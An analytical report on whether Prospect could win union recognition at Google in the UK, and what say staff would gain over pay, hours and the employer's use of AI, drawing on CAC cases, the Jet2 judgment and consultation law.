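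Two other changes in the Employment Rights Act 2025 might have helped the GMB more. One fixes the size of the bargaining unit on the day the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) receives the application, so later hiring should no longer dilute a union's support. The GMB had withdrawn an earlier application in 2023, saying that Amazon had diluted its support by bringing in more than 1,000 extra workers. Amazon said that it recruited regularly to meet demand. The CAC said in June that the change was due to take effect later in 2026.

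The other change is that unions now get access earlier in recognition cases. At Coventry, the GMB had no statutory right to hold meetings inside the warehouse until the ballot stage. By then it had been campaigning for a long time, and many workers had presumably made up their minds. The vote was so close that earlier access could easily have changed the result, though it could also have prompted Amazon to start its own campaign sooner.

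The Amazon result is a poor guide to how Google's staff would vote, because the two workforces differ. The Coventry workers were at one site, did fairly similar jobs and had a clear demand for higher hourly pay. Google's staff work in several offices and in jobs from engineering to advertising sales. Many are well paid, so Prospect would have to find other issues that matter to most of them. Job security is an obvious candidate, but engineers and salespeople may want different kinds of protection. Rapid hiring is also less of a threat to a union at Google, where the British headcount fell in 2024.

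The Coventry result is more useful as a warning about timing. A union that loses a ballot must generally wait three years before applying again for substantially the same group of workers. Prospect could apply as soon as it had 600 members in the assumed unit, but that would be a considerable risk. It would do better to wait until it had many more members, or good evidence that other staff would vote for it, although support may fade in the meantime.

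### The Wikimedia dispute

A more recent example involves office and technology staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia. On 24 June 2026 the CWU's technology branch, UTAW, asked for recognition for all the foundation's UK staff. A substantial majority of them were already members, according to UTAW's *Wikipedia Workers in Britain set global first by seeking union recognition* (2026). The two sides have since disagreed about which staff the union should represent.

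The foundation's UK staff formally work for Safeguard Global, a company that employs them on its behalf. Safeguard chose to negotiate, and in August it proposed excluding all managers, legal counsel and human resources associates, arguing that they would have a conflict of interest in collective bargaining. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that the employer's side also wanted to exclude people with access to confidential information.

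According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the union argues that managers work under the same conditions as everyone else and so should have the same right to help decide them. It also says that conflicts of interest would not arise in the way Safeguard suggests, because the foundation does not set employment conditions in that way. Safeguard told staff that the union had preferred to end voluntary discussions, a claim the union called misleading.

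UTAW applied to the CAC on 6 August, and the CAC confirmed two weeks later that UTAW had enough members. The CAC scheduled a hearing on the bargaining unit for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. No decision appears to have been reported by early December, so it is not yet known whether the managers will be included.

Even if the CAC kept to that date, settling the bargaining unit would have taken almost five months from the original request, in a workplace where most people had already joined the union. The foundation's American staff began their recognition process later and had voted overwhelmingly for a union by early September. Delay is therefore a real risk for Prospect even if recruitment goes well.

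The Wikimedia case provides little evidence about the effect of access, because the union built its majority before the new right existed. Wikimedia also has a much smaller workforce than Google, and many of its staff were already active in Wikipedia's volunteer community. People used to organising themselves online may need less help from a visiting union official than a typical Google employee would.

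The dispute over managers is more relevant. Google has many supervisors, as well as lawyers and human resources staff, and could object to including them for the same reasons. Excluding anyone with confidential information could rule out many more people at Google, where many work on unreleased products, although the CAC might well limit the exclusion to people with information about staff and pay.

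Excluding managers could help Prospect. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 people in the assumed unit were managers, lawyers or human resources staff, and that Prospect had 550 members, none of them in those jobs. Its members would make up 9% of the full unit, and the CAC would reject its application. Without those 1,000 people, they would make up 11%, and the application could proceed. Prospect would need to decide whom to exclude before it applied, because the CAC first tests membership in the unit the union has proposed.

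Managers left out of one bargaining unit can still seek collective bargaining through another. Almost 1,000 distribution staff at the supermarket chain Asda, including shift and department managers at 23 sites, won recognition through a ballot authorised by the CAC, according to GMB's *Asda managers score historic recognition win* (2025). Managers at Google could seek their own unit in the same way, but would have to recruit enough members among themselves.

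## Whether recognition would give staff a say over AI

Prospect wants a say in pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. If Google recognised the union voluntarily, the two sides could agree to bargain over all three. If Prospect had to win recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), Google would have to negotiate over AI only where it affected pay, hours or holidays.

### What a recognised union can negotiate

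The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* contains the statutory recognition procedure. As of June 2024, it defined collective bargaining for that procedure as "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The employer and the union can agree to add other subjects, before or after the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, but neither can make the other do so. The Employment Rights Act 2025 has since made recognition easier to win, but Google named the same three subjects when it rejected the CWU and Unite's request in May 2026, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported.

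The 1992 Act also has a much broader definition of collective bargaining, but it does not apply to recognition ordered by the CAC. The broader definition includes dismissals, discipline and the allocation of work, which staff worried about AI would probably want to negotiate over. If Google gave part of a team's work to an AI system, for example, it would be changing the allocation of work and might then dismiss people.

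Michael Wills, the minister who introduced the narrower definition, called it "a minimalist selection, which both employer and union are likely to find restrictive", according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). He expected these limits to encourage the two sides to agree a wider arrangement of their own.

The Jet2 case helps show how broadly "relating to" can be read. The pilots' union had won recognition at the airline through the CAC in 2010. It later proposed detailed rules for drawing up pilots' rosters, including a joint committee of managers and union representatives to monitor them. Jet2 refused to negotiate about most of the proposals, arguing that only the "core" terms on pay, hours and holidays counted. The High Court agreed with Jet2, but the Court of Appeal did not.

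The appeal judges held that a union can also negotiate about the procedures that determine pay and hours. The date an airline publishes its rosters relates to hours, and so does a committee that monitors them. A lounge for pilots on standby does not, as the union conceded. The judges accepted that some proposals would be too remote from pay, hours or holidays, and said this was a question of degree.

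One of their examples was pay that depends partly on an evaluation of performance. If Google used AI to rate its staff and the ratings affected their bonuses, Prospect could therefore argue that the rating system related to pay. The case did not involve AI, so applying it to other uses involves some guesswork:

| Hypothetical use of AI | Would Google have to negotiate? |
|---|---|
| Rating staff, where ratings affect pay | Probably |
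| Scheduling shifts or on-call duty | Probably |
| Monitoring keystrokes for security | Probably not, unless the results affect pay or hours |
| Taking over part of a team's work | Probably only over changes to the team's pay or hours |
| Selling AI to a military customer | Almost certainly not |

The last row covers the main ethical demands of DeepMind's staff, which Google could refuse to discuss even if the CWU and Unite won recognition there.

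Flexible working is partly covered. A request for different working hours clearly relates to hours, but working from home changes where people work, so Google might refuse to negotiate over it. Prospect could point out that the judges took a broad view of location when they held that a rule giving pilots their days off at their home base related to hours.

An employer that has to negotiate can still refuse to agree. The judges said that Jet2 could turn down any proposal it thought would damage its business.

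The standard bargaining method, which the CAC can impose if the two sides cannot agree on one, also leaves the employer considerable freedom. The two sides normally discuss the union's proposals once a year. The employer must talk to the union before it changes contractual terms affecting pay, hours or holidays, but a new AI tool will often not change those terms. In that case, Google could introduce the tool in February and not hear Prospect's proposals about it until the following January.

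### Other rights to be consulted

Several other laws give staff some say over new technology, and most of them do not depend on recognition. Prospect's *Digital technology* (2021), a guide for its workplace representatives, describes the main ones:

| Legal route | When it applies | What the employer must do | Recognition needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy consultation | The employer plans at least 20 redundancies within 90 days | Consult staff representatives about the plans | No |
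| Information and consultation | At least 2% of employees request it | Set up arrangements for informing and consulting staff | No |
| Disclosure of information | A union needs the information for collective bargaining | Provide it on request, in line with good practice | Yes |
| Health and safety | New technology could affect safety or cause excessive stress | Consult staff or union safety representatives | No |
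| Data protection | The use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Assess the risks first and, where appropriate, seek workers' views | No |

Employers must also consult statutorily recognised unions about training, as Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (1)* notes. This could include training staff to use AI or to move into other work.

Redundancy consultation tends to come too late to influence the choice of technology. By the time a company proposes job cuts, it may already have built or bought the system that prompted them. The duty to consult also does not apply if a team shrinks only because the company stops replacing people who leave.

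Information and consultation arrangements could start much earlier, because they can cover changes to working conditions and employment prospects. In a workforce of 6,000, 120 employees would have to ask for them, compared with the 600 members Prospect would need before it could apply for recognition. An existing consultation agreement at Google could make a request harder. Even if the request succeeded, Google would have to listen to its staff but could still go ahead with its plans.

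The right to information could help a recognised union find out about AI projects. According to Prospect's guide, official guidance says this information may include planned changes in work methods or equipment. But the right covers only information the union needs for collective bargaining. If Prospect could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, Google might argue that the union did not need to know which coding tools the company planned to introduce.

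#### Data protection

Data protection law is most relevant when an employer uses AI to monitor or assess people. Prospect's guide says that employers must inform and consult workers "in all cases where workers' data is extracted". This overstates the law. Article 35 of the UK's data protection regulation requires employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. They have to seek the views of workers or their representatives only "where appropriate", and can protect their commercial interests when they do.

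The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found that employers and others were unsure whether they had to consult workers about monitoring. It explained in *Consultation on draft employment practices and data protection* that it had meant employers should discuss their plans with workers, and it reworded its guidance accordingly. In most cases, employers must tell workers about monitoring before it starts.

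According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidance says employers should seek and record workers' views, or record a good reason for not doing so. Ashfords' *Information Commissioner's Office guidance on monitoring workers* adds that monitoring may often require a formal impact assessment. A union could question that assessment but could not insist on a different outcome.

The IPPR, a think tank, has called for a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers and unions about it. It has also proposed new bargaining rights and suggested that employers might have to negotiate over introducing AI. A duty to disclose and consult would help staff at companies with no recognised union, which currently include Google.

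### What Prospect wants

Prospect has argued for years that employers should bargain over AI and data "just like pay, terms and conditions". Andrew Pakes, then its research director, told Computer Weekly that the union hoped any collective agreement would "eventually" cover data and technology. The word "eventually" suggests Prospect knew it would have to persuade many employers.

The 2021 guide encourages representatives to negotiate a "technology agreement", which sets rules for introducing new systems. Its checklist covers, among other things:

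- consultation at every stage, from planning and buying a system to reviewing how it works
- a standing committee or working group to examine proposals in detail
- advance assessments of the effects on equality, safety and the quality of work
- limits on monitoring and on using data collected for one purpose for another
- human review of automated decisions
- training for people who lose some or all of their work to technology.

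Most of this concerns how a company makes decisions, so Google could accept much of it without giving up any AI product. It contains no promise that nobody will lose their job. By contrast, a model policy in *Negotiating on AI*, from UNISON, one of Britain's largest unions, commits the employer to aim to avoid compulsory redundancies. Prospect's wider policy agenda goes further than its checklist by also calling for "co-determination" of how technology is developed and used at work, which would give workers a share in those decisions.

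Prospect also wants new legislation. *AI and tech at work*, from Bectu, the union's media and entertainment section, calls on the government to pass an AI and employment bill drafted by the Trades Union Congress. It also calls for a right to disconnect outside working hours, and for workers to own the data their employers collect about them.

Prospect's *Work, equality & employment rights* (2026), a survey with 5,821 responses, gives some idea of what the union's members worry about. About 640 of the responses (11%) came from people in IT and telecoms. In that group, 31% reported misleading output from AI, 29% had concerns about privacy or data security, 20% reported unfair or shifting performance expectations, and 16% had more work because they had to correct AI's mistakes.

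These figures describe Prospect's existing members, many of whom may work for telecoms companies, so Google's staff could have different concerns. Software engineers who build AI may be better at spotting its errors, but they may also face more pressure to use it. The survey complaint about performance expectations would be the easiest to raise in statutory bargaining, provided performance affected pay.

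### What Google's staff have asked for

The petition that the Alphabet Workers Union delivered in California in July 2026 asked for protection from job cuts and did not seek control over AI. The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* lists four demands:

- Google should guarantee severance pay at least as generous as the packages it offered in January 2023.
- It should offer voluntary exit packages before making compulsory cuts.
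- It should stop using quotas in performance ratings.
- It should let workers on visas take severance as extended paid leave, which would give them time to find a new sponsor.

KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) describes the last option as a way to preserve healthcare and immigration status.

The Next Web reported that much of the staff's unease was about how AI would change their work, and that the campaign was mainly about who should bear the burden of that change. Google has not confirmed that AI caused its job cuts, according to TechSpot, and it denies forcing managers to give a particular distribution of ratings.

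The campaign began in January 2025 with about 400 signatures, and had 2,000 by April that year and more than 4,500 by July 2026. The signatories make up only about 2.4% of Google's worldwide workforce, which KQED puts at over 190,000. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone in the UK signed.

These demands would fit British bargaining law better than a general demand for a say over AI. Ratings that affect bonuses probably relate to pay, and Prospect could make a reasonable case that severance does too. Voluntary exits would be harder to include, but staff representatives could propose them in a redundancy consultation. Prospect might therefore achieve more by negotiating over what happens to people whose work AI changes than by trying to influence which AI systems Google buys or builds.

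Staff at Meta have objected more directly to a use of AI. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that over 1,600 had signed a petition against a programme that trains AI models on data it collects about how employees use their computers. Employees put up flyers about the petition in at least five American offices. If Meta ran such a programme in Britain, data protection law would probably give staff a better starting point than statutory bargaining, since the programme need not affect anyone's pay or hours.

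### Agreements that cover technology

The best-known union contract on technology at a Google workplace is the December 2024 agreement for Accenture's Google Help staff, which does not bind Google. Fortune reported these terms:

- Accenture may not monitor their keystrokes or mouse movements.
- A committee must consider workers' views on software tools.
- Workers have a permanent option to work from home.
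- When there are job cuts, workers get six weeks of paid time to look for another position.

The ban on monitoring is the clearest of these terms, because workers can tell whether Accenture has broken it. The committee is weaker, since management must consider in good faith what workers say but does not have to follow it. Tahlia Kirk, one of the union's negotiators, thought the committee should help curb the misuse of AI. Fortune published its report on the day of the vote, too early to know whether the committee would change anything.

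The contract also came too late for many of the people who had campaigned for it, because Accenture had laid off most of the original bargaining unit the year before. Google said the contract was a matter between Accenture and its workers, and Alphabet refused to negotiate with the workers even after the American labour board ruled that it was their joint employer.

American law requires employers to bargain over more working conditions than British statutory recognition does, so the contract is not a reliable guide to what Prospect could win through the CAC. It better indicates what Google might accept in a voluntary agreement, because none of its terms would stop the company from developing or selling AI.

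Prospect's guide gives some British examples from before 2022. At BT, the telecoms company, Prospect members set up a sub-committee on data rights. The sub-committee obtained assurances and rules on the use of monitoring data and the use of machine learning to redesign work, but important issues remained unresolved. Northumbrian Water agreed with its unions that drivers could see all the data that tracking devices in their vehicles collected about them.

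The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, a government body, wanted staff to use new technology and be easier to contact so that they could work more flexibly. Prospect negotiated significantly higher pay for professional staff in return. A union at Google could use the same approach even if the company refused to bargain over AI itself. If Google wanted engineers to supervise AI systems in the evenings, for example, it would have to negotiate over their hours, and Prospect could ask for training or limits on monitoring as part of the deal.

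Staff may not be able to enforce every promise in such a deal. In an earlier case discussed in the Jet2 judgment, British Airways had agreed minimum cabin crew numbers with a union. The Court of Appeal decided that individual crew members could not enforce the minimum, because a few people could then have stopped a flight. A promise to keep a minimum number of people on a team after introducing AI might run into the same problem, so Prospect would need the agreement to state clearly who could enforce it.

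### The employers' objections

Employers worry that bargaining would slow changes they need to make quickly. Jet2 argued that the pilots' proposals would take away the flexibility an airline needs, but the company remained free to reject them.

That is a good answer to the fear that a union could block a new system, but negotiations take up managers' time even when they end in refusal. Yearly bargaining is also badly suited to AI tools that may change several times between rounds. A standing committee like the one the pilots proposed would be more practical. The judges said its monthly meetings would not count as collective bargaining, so a union and an employer could negotiate the committee's role once and let it deal with individual tools as they arrived.

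Consultation can also be a burden. One respondent to the ICO said that having to consult workers might prevent monitoring altogether, and that being open about it and assessing the risks should be enough. Unions might reply that a monitoring scheme is probably not very important if the employer would rather drop it than discuss it with staff.

Google objects that it already talks to its staff. When American employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union, the company said it would continue "engaging directly with all our employees", Fortune (2021) reported. Google made much the same point in its statement on the Prospect agreement, which Kelly quoted.

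This objection is stronger for AI than for pay. A recognised union can make Google negotiate over pay, which an internal staff group cannot do. On many uses of AI, the law would entitle the union only to consultation, which Google could also offer an internal group. The union's main advantage would be that it could trade one subject for another, for example by accepting a smaller pay rise in return for a technology agreement. A group that does not negotiate pay has much less to offer.

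Employers can also benefit from hearing objections early. The Animal and Plant Health Agency, another government body, introduced software that told field staff which farms to visit and in what order. Prospect's branch worried that managers might also use it to monitor performance. The agency abandoned the software because it was less efficient than letting staff plan their own visits. The union cannot take credit for that decision, but the agency might have saved some money by asking staff first.
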